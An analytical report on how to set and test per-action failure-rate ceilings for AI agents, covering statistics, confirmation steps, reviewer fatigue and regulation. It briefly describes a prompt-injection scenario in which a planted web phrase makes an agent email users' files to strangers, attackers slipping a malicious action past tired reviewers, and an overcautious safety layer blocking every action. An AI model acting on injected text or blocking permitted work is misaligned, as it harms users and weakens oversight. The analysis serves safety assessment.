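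If the judge notices only a fraction d of the dangerous failures, showing a failure rate below p takes about 3/(pd) trials. GPT-4 caught 7 of 45 invalid plans in the block-stacking experiment. At that detection rate, showing a failure rate below 1 in a million would take about 19 million trials. Extra trials don't help with failures the judge never recognises, such as deleting a file that looks like junk but that the user wanted to keep.

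The last assumption fails when the maker changes the agent, even to repair it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. A maker that finds one failure in 3 million trials and fixes the cause therefore can't discard that failure and treat the test as failure-free.

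### From a safety function to a language model

The formula suits a simple safety function of the kind IEC 61508 covers. Zhao compares such a function with a service built on a language model. The main differences are these:

| | IEC 61508 safety function | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | One demand on the function | One task, possibly over several turns |
| Failure | The function doesn't do what its specification requires | Ranges from an awkward phrase to a serious error, and may depend on the user |
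| Judge | The specification, plant records and logs | Rules, people or other models, which may disagree or share a bias |
| Independence | Plausible if the system resets between demands | Doubtful, because conversations, memory and shared documents link the results |
| Mix of requests | Engineers can justify it for a particular plant | Varies between users and over time |
| Version | Fixed software and hardware | The model, prompts, filters and document search can all change |

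Zhao nevertheless thinks the same kind of claim is possible, and gives the example of a customer-support system that answers billing questions. The company would accept a version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of conversations with severe failures, such as materially wrong billing advice or disclosure of private account information, was below 2.5%. Zhao calls the 2.5% hypothetical and doesn't recommend it for real systems.

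In the example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the company can't accept the system because the upper bound is 2.9% and needs to be below 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce about these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need roughly 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. With no failures, 119 conversations would be enough.

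The support system in the example is easier to assess than an office agent because it can't change anyone's account. Zhao leaves agents to future research, noting that an assessor would also have to examine intermediate actions and side effects, even when the final answer looks right.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

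Having several programs vote on each output doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, at least two should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared mistakes make them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would think the system about 300 times safer than it is.

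Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. To an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for time t0 without failing has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. An agent that had completed 3 million actions without a failure would therefore have a 50% chance of completing another 3 million without one. The chance would be 95% for only about the next 158,000 actions.

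Debugging closes the gap only slowly. In data from one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Under British nuclear guidelines of the period, an operator could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to add a separate system.

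According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely low failure rates this way.

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars have driven 220 million driverless miles, which is still less than the 275 million needed.

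Office agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because they act less often and a test can skip the time between actions. The flight software in Butler and Finelli's example handles ten inputs a second, and testing it would take 1.1 million years. They calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. An agent that pays one bill a day acts just as rarely, though each test payment might take ten seconds. A thousand copies in a simulated bank could then complete 3 million payments in about eight hours, or 3 billion in almost a year.

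In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. They wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the doubts were now about whether the simulation and the judge of its results could be trusted. Having a person spend ten seconds checking each of the 3 million payments would cost about $166,000 at $20 an hour, so a maker would probably leave most of the judging to software.

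### Adding evidence from outside the test

A maker usually knows something about its agent before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but a convenient guess about the failure rate can decide the outcome. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version. The assessor mainly has to state a probability θ that the system already meets an ambitious target rate ε, and the method assumes the worst about nearly everything else. For a test without failures, their result implies that 95% confidence in a less strict limit p takes about

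n = ln[0.95(1 − θ) / (0.05θ)] / (p − ε)

They apply the method to driverless cars, using the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the target. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. For an agent with a limit of 1 in a million and a target of 1 in 100 million, the formula gives about 755,000 trials if the assessor is 90% sure, 3 million at 50% and 5.2 million at 10%.

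With a prior belief of 95%, the formula requires no trials, so the conclusion depends on whether the assessor can justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately. A spending limit in ordinary code might qualify, but it is hard to see what would justify a prior belief of 90% for a language model alone. The method also becomes very strict after failures. A fleet that had caused 43 deaths would need about 79 billion miles to support a claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

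A maker can also reduce the number of trials by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and reweighting the results. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 involves a linked folder, and that all dangerous failures happen in those actions. The overall failure rate is then below 1 in a million if the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those actions, which takes 2,995 clean trials to show instead of 3 million. But if the maker is wrong about where the failures happen, it again needs about 3 million trials to show that the other actions are safe. Zhao warns that reweighting can't replace observations from situations the test left out.

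Real use supplies evidence much faster than most tests. With 100,000 customers, the imaginary office agent would take 3 million actions in about ten and a half hours. But any failures would harm those customers, who might not notice them at once. If the agent failed once in 10,000 actions and nobody noticed for a week, it would make about 4,800 dangerous mistakes, compared with about five if it had only 100 customers. A maker therefore has good reason to release an agent gradually and keep checking a random sample of its actions. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system that stops checking a model because it has done well won't detect whether the model later gets worse.

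### Estimating rare language-model failures

Researchers have recently adapted rare-event statistics to language models, which can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random and the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

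They then found a way to measure such rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers couldn't use it on most commercial models. It also measures only one request at a time, and an innocent rewording of that request could change the result by several orders of magnitude.

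Testers can also extrapolate from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and use it to predict the worst cases among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to enforce a ceiling on failure rates, since an agent with a forecast of 1 in a million might fail once in 100,000 actions.

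*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often a model gives an extremely long answer, for example, a tester could find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining answers represent the longest 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

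However, they warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because their prompts come from a mathematical construction and not from users. The method also needs a scale of severity to guide its search. Answers can get gradually longer, but an agent usually either deletes the wrong folder or doesn't, so there may be few near misses to learn from. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's simulation of real use, which tests realistic conversations, loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

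*SCARCE* (2026) applies a related method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. None of these studies measured how often an agent takes a dangerous action in response to an ordinary request.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The sample-size formula is valid only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the agent will meet, and this condition fails when an attacker chooses what the agent meets. Suppose that one web page in a billion contains a phrase that makes an agent email its user's files to a stranger. A test on 3 million random pages would miss the phrase 99.7% of the time, and ordinary users would almost never come across it. But an attacker who found the phrase could put it on a popular page, where it would affect every agent that read the page.

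The average rate Σ w(x) q(x) no longer measures the danger, because the attacker can find a request x with a high failure probability q(x) and make it common, which raises w(x). Changing the defences doesn't make the average valid again, because the attacker can change the request too. Jones and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that attackers don't adapt. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

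A maker can still describe how much effort testers put into attacking the agent. It might report that ten experienced testers who knew the agent's defences each spent 500 hours trying to make it pay a stranger, and none succeeded. This would be useful evidence, but it isn't a failure rate, and it becomes less reassuring as attackers learn new methods.

The maker can offer a stronger claim about what the agent cannot do. Samani and Atkeson explain that an independently verified check blocks forbidden actions however often the model attempts them. If a payment service refuses transfers above $500 and allows three a day, an attacker with full control of the agent can steal at most $1,500 a day through the service. As long as the attacker can't change those limits, the maker can claim this without estimating how often attacks succeed.

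### Whether a claim survives the next update

Although a test result strictly applies only to the version tested, evidence from an old version can help support claims about a new one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives a major update. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because its assessment included a 90% belief that it met the ambitious target, whereas the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse.

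The same method applies to the agent that completed 755,000 clean trials. Its replacement would need about 200,000 trials if the assessor was already 99% sure that it was no worse, and about 1.9 million if the assessor was 80% sure. A new language model can easily be better at most tasks and worse at a few, so 99% confidence would be hard to defend.

Frequent updates also give a maker more chances to pass by luck. If it tested 20 versions that were all at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. A regulator would therefore need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

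Whether regulators can use a claim about an agent's failure rate before it goes out of date depends largely on how strict the claim is. If a thousand simulated copies can test a limit of 1 in a million in eight hours, the maker can repeat the test for every update. Testing a limit of 1 in a billion would take the same copies almost a year, and by then the maker would probably have replaced the model.

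Zhao proposes that each claim identify the version, the users and the method of judging failures. Each claim should also include a review date and list the changes that require an earlier review, and lighter monitoring should continue between full tests. A regulator could build this into something like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

Evidence about a safeguard can stay valid longer than evidence about the model, because the maker can leave a safeguard such as a $500 payment limit unchanged through many model updates. But a new model may make different mistakes, including more that the limit doesn't catch, so the maker would still have to check what share of the new model's dangerous actions the limit stops.

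## Deriving per-action ceilings for agents

No law or technical standard appears to set a maximum failure rate per action for general-purpose agents. AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, prefers to avoid such general numbers. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on how banks and other institutions should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* asked the Board to list common factors for judging how much an AI system matters while "avoiding universal numerical thresholds".

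A maker or regulator can still derive a ceiling from how much harm it will tolerate, much as engineers do for a chemical plant's emergency shutdown. The ceilings calculated below are illustrations and don't come from any law or standard.

### From a tolerable loss to a ceiling

The calculation starts with a specific harm, because misfiling an email and emptying a bank account should have different limits. One example is an irreversible loss above €1,000, such as a payment to a stranger who has already withdrawn the money.

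Someone then has to choose how often such a loss may happen. Suppose they allow one per 10,000 user-years, where a user-year is one person using the agent for a year. A person who used it for 50 years would have about a 0.5% chance of suffering one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators mainly choose such figures by looking at risks that people already accept, by copying other industries (as most seem to do), or by weighing costs against benefits.

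The last step is to divide by the number of actions that could cause the loss. The imaginary office agent takes 25,000 actions a year, but suppose only 20 of them are payments above €1,000. The ceiling is then

10^-4 / 20 = 5 × 10^-6

The agent may therefore make this mistake on at most 1 in 200,000 large payments. Dividing by all 25,000 actions would give a limit of 1 in 250 million, which is needlessly strict for actions such as sending calendar invitations.

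Other methods give looser limits. If a confirmation costs 2 cents and prevents a €1,000 loss, the Hand formula's break-even probability is 1 in 50,000. The EU lets card payments of up to €500 skip the full security check if fraud is no more than 1 in 10,000 by value. A ceiling of 1 in 200,000 is four times as strict as the Hand formula's limit and 20 times as strict as the EU's, so a regulator could reasonably choose a higher ceiling.

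Even under this ceiling, a popular product could cause frequent losses. With ten million users, an agent at the limit would cause 1,000 irreversible losses a year, or almost three a day. *AI Risk*, by the insurer Allianz, warns of the same effect when companies use AI at scale.

### Crediting a confirmation step

The ceiling applies to the agent together with its safeguards, so the model can be allowed to fail more often if a safeguard catches some of its mistakes. Suppose the payment service asks the user to confirm each large payment on a screen that the agent can't alter, and that users miss 1 wrong payment in 100. If their misses are independent of the model's mistakes, the model can be allowed to fail on 1 in 2,000 large payments (5 × 10^-4).

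Some mistakes would fool both. A forged invoice with the right logo and a plausible amount might convince the agent to pay it and the user to approve it. Let β be the share of the model's mistakes that always get past the user for such reasons, much like the beta factor for redundant valves, and let m be the share of the remaining mistakes that users miss. With a tolerable frequency F and n exposed actions a year, the model's limit is

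p = F / (n × [β + (1 − β)m])

If β is 10% and m is 1%, then 10.9% of the model's mistakes get through. The model's limit falls to about 4.6 × 10^-5, or 1 in 22,000, which is 11 times stricter than the limit without shared mistakes.

| What the maker tests | Highest failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and confirmation together | 5 × 10^-6 | About 600,000 |
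| Model alone, if its mistakes and the user's are independent | 5 × 10^-4 | About 6,000 |
| Model alone, if 10% of mistakes defeat both | 4.6 × 10^-5 | About 65,000 |

The two smaller tests cover only the model, so the maker also has to show that the confirmation step works. To show that users miss fewer than 1 mistake in 100, it needs a test in which users catch all of 299 mistakes. If these have to be the model's own mistakes, and the model makes one in 2,000 payments, collecting 299 takes about 600,000 payments, as many as testing the agent and the confirmation step together.

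The maker can save time by planting mistakes for users to find. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and the tester is unlikely to think of every mistake that would fool both the model and the user. Such a test will therefore tend to underestimate β.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the case in which 10% of mistakes get past both the model and the user, and changes one assumption at a time.

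| Assumption | Original value | New value | Model's limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 4.6 × 10^-5 |
| Tolerable frequency | 1 in 10,000 user-years | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 × 10^-4 |
| Tolerable frequency | 1 in 10,000 user-years | 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 × 10^-6 |
| Large payments a year | 20 | 200 | 4.6 × 10^-6 |
| Mistakes that defeat both (β) | 10% | 1% | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| Mistakes that defeat both (β) | 10% | 50% | 9.9 × 10^-6 |
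| Other mistakes that users miss (m) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |
| Other mistakes that users miss (m) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 9.1 × 10^-6 |

The per-action ceiling rises in proportion to the tolerable frequency and falls in proportion to the number of exposed actions. The tolerable frequency is a value judgement. The number of exposed actions depends on the customer, so a business that makes 200 large payments a year needs an agent that fails a tenth as often per action as the office user's.

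Users who were ten times as careful would raise the model's limit by only 8%, because most of the mistakes that get through are in the 10% that the user and the agent share. Reducing those shared mistakes from 10% to 1% would raise the limit more than fivefold. A maker should therefore focus less on making users concentrate and more on giving them information that didn't come from the agent. For example, the confirmation screen could show the account holder's name from the bank's records instead of the agent's summary of the invoice.

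The calculation also assumes that every wrong payment becomes a loss. If banks recovered half of them in full, all the limits would double.

### Users who approve without reading

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is probably optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, for instance because they made only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. A payment to the wrong account can look as normal as the defective code did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that people reviewing a long display of a computer-use agent's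 steps missed small errors with large effects.

Many users don't review agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains.

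*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. But Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users, who approve more actions automatically, interrupt their agents more often, so they may be supervising differently.

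*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then gets steadily worse, and from about the 65th request catches only one in five. Asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about only 64% of actions. Both figures are high partly because the 125 test actions were deliberately difficult, and the shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption. Still, the model shows how asking a reviewer to confirm more actions could make an agent less safe.

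If users missed 80% of the mistakes they could have caught, the office agent's model would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 164,000 large payments. The limit without any confirmation is 1 in 200,000, so asking users to confirm would loosen it only slightly. An agent that asks only before its 20 large payments a year is much less likely to tire users than one that asks before all 25,000 actions.

Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action placed after 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the system asked for approval of about 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked for approval of about 26%.

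### Four severity tiers

The same method gives a range of ceilings for each severity tier. The lowest tier uses all 25,000 of the office agent's actions. The others assume 1,000 actions a year that could cause a recoverable loss, 20 that could cause a serious, irreversible loss, and 12 that could kill someone, such as monthly medicine orders. The precedents use different units, including flight hours and shares of payment value, so they support only the rough size of each range.

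| Worst harm | Ceiling per action | What one user would experience at that rate | Nearest precedents | Could present agents show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily undone, such as a wrong calendar entry | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | One error every two weeks to one every working day | Minor aircraft failures: 10^-3 per flight hour | Yes, with 300 to 3,000 clean trials |
| Recoverable at some cost, such as a wrong refund | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | One in ten years to one a year | EU payment fraud limits: 0.005% to 0.13% by value | Perhaps for narrow tasks, with 3,000 to 30,000 trials |
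| Serious and irreversible, such as a large payment to a stranger | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | One in 50,000 years to one in 5,000 | Major aircraft failures: 10^-5 per flight hour; ballot scanners: at most 1 error in 500,000 positions during testing | Not for the model alone; 300,000 to 3 million trials |
| Possible death | 10^-9 to 10^-7 | One in 80 million years to one in 800,000 | HSE's broadly acceptable risk: 10^-6 a year; hazardous and catastrophic aircraft failures: 10^-7 and 10^-9 per flight hour | No; 30 million to 3 billion trials |

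The answers in the last column are judgements, because nobody publishes the rates needed to settle them. The best agent in the airline tests broke a rule about once in 500 actions, assuming five database changes per run. That rate meets the looser end of the first tier but is too high for the second. A maker might achieve a lower rate on a single task, such as paying recurring bills. MLCommons (2026), an industry and academic consortium, warns that existing agent benchmarks were not designed to inform deployment decisions.

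In the highest tier, strict development methods partly fill the gap for conventional software, but they can't fill it for agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Independent safeguards can make even the highest tier manageable for some tasks. In an invented example, a pharmacist stops nine in ten wrong medicine orders, and one in 100 of the rest is fatal. To keep deaths below 10^-7 per order, the agent must get fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders wrong. A maker could test that with about 30,000 orders if it had good evidence of how often the pharmacist catches errors.

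Makers also need clear rules for assigning actions to tiers. Turan prompted three versions of a language model to act as different kinds of reviewer and classify the 125 test actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more, but a rule such as "any payment above €1,000" leaves less room for disagreement than one such as "any risky payment".

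### Published proposals

Koessler and colleagues propose limits for much larger harms, such as terrorists using an AI system to acquire a biological weapon. A risk threshold would be the highest acceptable probability of such an event. They recommend that companies use these thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra precautions. The thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and there is little data from past incidents.

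That objection applies in full to mistakes that could kill someone, but it is weaker for everyday mistakes, because when an agent makes millions of payments, its maker can count the failures.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, an informal proposal on a website, comes closest to a table of ceilings for AI. Its targets include one in 1,000 operations for general software, one in a million uses for medical devices and one in a billion hours for aviation. It also limits the risk of a 30-second AI task to roughly one in a billion, which is the risk of a fatal accident in 30 seconds of airline flight (airliners have about one per 10 million flight hours). This would make sense only if every 30 seconds of an agent's work were as dangerous as 30 seconds of flight. It is better to count the actions that can cause the harm, as in the calculation for large payments.

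*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* derives a limit for a whole system from the reliability of its parts. In its example, a care robot's plan has to pass three layers. One checks the user's intentions and the rules, another checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls the robot's movements. If the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the robot is safe at least 77% of the time:

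0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

More favourable assumptions raise this to about 86%. The percentages are illustrative, and the paper presents its formulas as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates".

The robot's three layers check for different problems, so a single layer's failure is enough to cause harm, whereas a confirmation step catches the model's mistakes, so harm requires both the model and the step to fail. In the worst case, the three layers' failure rates add up. To guarantee a total failure rate of at most 5 × 10^-6 without further information, each layer could fail only about once in 600,000 uses.

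Rabanser and colleagues want the requirements to depend on how independently the agent acts. They argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant whose work somebody checks, but not in an agent that acts alone. They suggest that organisations require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot to real use, but don't propose any. The payment calculation can be used to set one. Without a confirmation step, the model's limit falls from 4.6 × 10^-5 to 5 × 10^-6, about nine times as strict.

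*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes three levels of control instead of a numerical ceiling. Agents could take low-risk actions automatically, but would need a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and verification through an independent channel for high-risk ones.

*CASEL* (2026) makes this choice separately for each action. A controller estimates the probability that the action is wrong, multiplies it by the severity of the consequences, then decides whether to proceed, check further, try the action in an isolated environment, ask the user or stop. It can also keep a running total of the risk. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies a similar idea to a budget. Each action with outside effects uses up part of a financial reserve, and the system can replace an action with a safer one that the contract specifies in advance. Both methods adapt to the situation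 better than a fixed ceiling, but they require an estimate of each action's risk. Estimating that risk accurately enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million may be harder than estimating an average.

Insurers already write numerical limits into contracts. Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million in cover if an AI system misses an agreed accuracy target, such as catching 95% of manufacturing defects or 98% of fraudulent transactions, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says in the article that the threshold is "not a one-size-fits-all number". The insurer needs past predictions and outcomes to judge whether a target is realistic. Such records work well for a 2% failure rate, but at 1 in 200,000, a million payments would contain only about five failures, which gives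 the insurer little to base a price on.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, focuses on controls. An auditor assessing a bank's agent might look for a list of permitted tools, transaction limits and a log, then try to make the agent issue an unauthorised refund. The bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies that pass could get better insurance terms, according to Fortune (2025). The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation profile for each deployment. A company that adopted a ceiling could sensibly record it there.

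### Objections to a ceiling

A precise ceiling depends on moral choices, even though it can look like a technical result. Here, the choices are to tolerate one loss per 10,000 user-years and to set the line at €1,000, which is a minor nuisance for some people and a month's rent for others. Established regulators also disagree widely about acceptable risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million years to one in 100 billion years.

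They reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a product, without stating them. People can at least dispute a published figure. This is a good reason for regulators to choose the figure after public consultation, as Koessler and colleagues prefer, but it doesn't make any particular figure correct.

An agent can also meet its ceiling on average while causing many losses at once. If its ten million users suffer 1,000 losses a year, spread evenly, it meets the ceiling. It would have the same average over ten years if a single faulty update cost 10,000 people their money on the same day and it otherwise worked perfectly. Banks and courts would find the second case much harder to handle.

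Building standards set stricter limits for failures that spread. In Zamalloa-Chion's list, the American target for an ordinary home is about 1 failure in 33,000 years if the damage is gradual and local, but 1 in 1.4 million years if it is sudden and widespread. Agents could similarly have a separate limit on how many people a single fault may affect. A maker that released each update to 1% of its users first, and noticed the fault before going further, would cut the 10,000 losses to about 100. AIUC also suggests that financial authorities monitor how many institutions rely on the same model and how long it takes to reverse a mistake.

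Companies could try to meet the ceilings by changing how they divide or count actions. An agent that pays a €3,000 bill in four instalments of €750 never makes a payment above €1,000. A maker could also count choosing the payee, entering the amount and sending the money as three actions, which would cut the agent's failure rate per action to a third. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that companies can game reliability scores.

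The second trick fails if the regulator fixes the tolerable frequency per user-year and recalculates the ceiling. Counting three times as many exposed actions then makes the ceiling three times as strict, so the maker gains nothing. Preventing the first trick requires a rule that adds up related payments. American regulators made a similar change for rocket launches, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. This left the total almost unchanged but removed any advantage in moving a risk from one category to another.

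Perhaps the most serious objection is that a ceiling could keep people from using an agent that is safer than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that people send 1 in 20,000 large payments to the wrong account, and an agent does so once in 100,000. If ten million users make 200 million large payments a year, they would lose money 10,000 times by themselves and 2,000 times with the agent. A ceiling of one failure in 200,000 payments would ban this agent and cause 8,000 extra losses a year.

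One solution is to use the human error rate as the ceiling when someone has measured it. Another is to require the agent to meet the ceiling only when it acts without confirmation, as the EU's fraud limits do for card payments. A regulator might still want the agent to do better than people, because a person who mistypes an account number can see what went wrong, and because an agent's mistakes may fall on the same few users. But 8,000 avoidable losses is a lot to accept for those reasons.

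The paper on the three-layer architecture acknowledges an extreme version of the same problem, in which a sufficiently cautious layer could meet its safety target by blocking every action.

### Caps, undo periods and strict liability

A regulator could also limit the harm without setting a failure rate. The table compares the options for ten million users who together make 200 million large payments a year through a model that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. Each mistake costs €2,000 unless someone reverses it.

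| Rule | Irreversible losses above €1,000 each year | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | Mostly users |
| Ceiling of 1 in 200,000 | At most 1,000, if the evidence is right | Mostly users |
| Agents may not make large payments | None by agents | Users make these payments themselves |
| Undo period in which users notice 90% of mistakes | 2,000 | Mostly users |
| Strict liability | Up to 20,000 | The maker, if users claim |

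The model would not meet the ceiling by itself. Even with the confirmation step that lets 10.9% of mistakes through, it would cause 2,180 losses, so the maker would need a better model or another safeguard.

A cap on payments is the easiest rule to verify, because an inspector only has to check a few lines of code and confirm that the agent can't change them. But it forces users to make large payments by hand. If each one takes three minutes and the user's time is worth €20 an hour, the cap costs each user €20 a year and prevents an average loss of €4. The confirmation step would cost about €1.10 at ten seconds a payment and prevent most of the same loss. A cap makes more sense for an agent that rarely needs to make large payments, or whose failure rate is unknown.

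A mandatory undo period keeps the agent useful. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent that runs computer networks, automatically reverses changes that go wrong, and limits how far the effects of any change can spread. All of its reversals finished within the set time. Networks suit this approach because software can detect a fault quickly and restore the earlier settings. An undo period works less well when only the user can recognise the mistake, and it can't undo the disclosure of a secret once someone has read it.

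Strict liability doesn't require anyone to know the failure rate before a product is sold. If every affected user claimed, the maker would pay €40 million a year, or €4 per user, and would add the undo period if it cost less than the €36 million it would save. If only one in ten claimed, the undo period would save the maker only €3.6 million. Strict liability is therefore weakest when losses are small enough for people to ignore. It is also weakest when losses are so large that the maker can't pay. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing deaths, and a ceiling would be most valuable for fatal failures but hardest to test.
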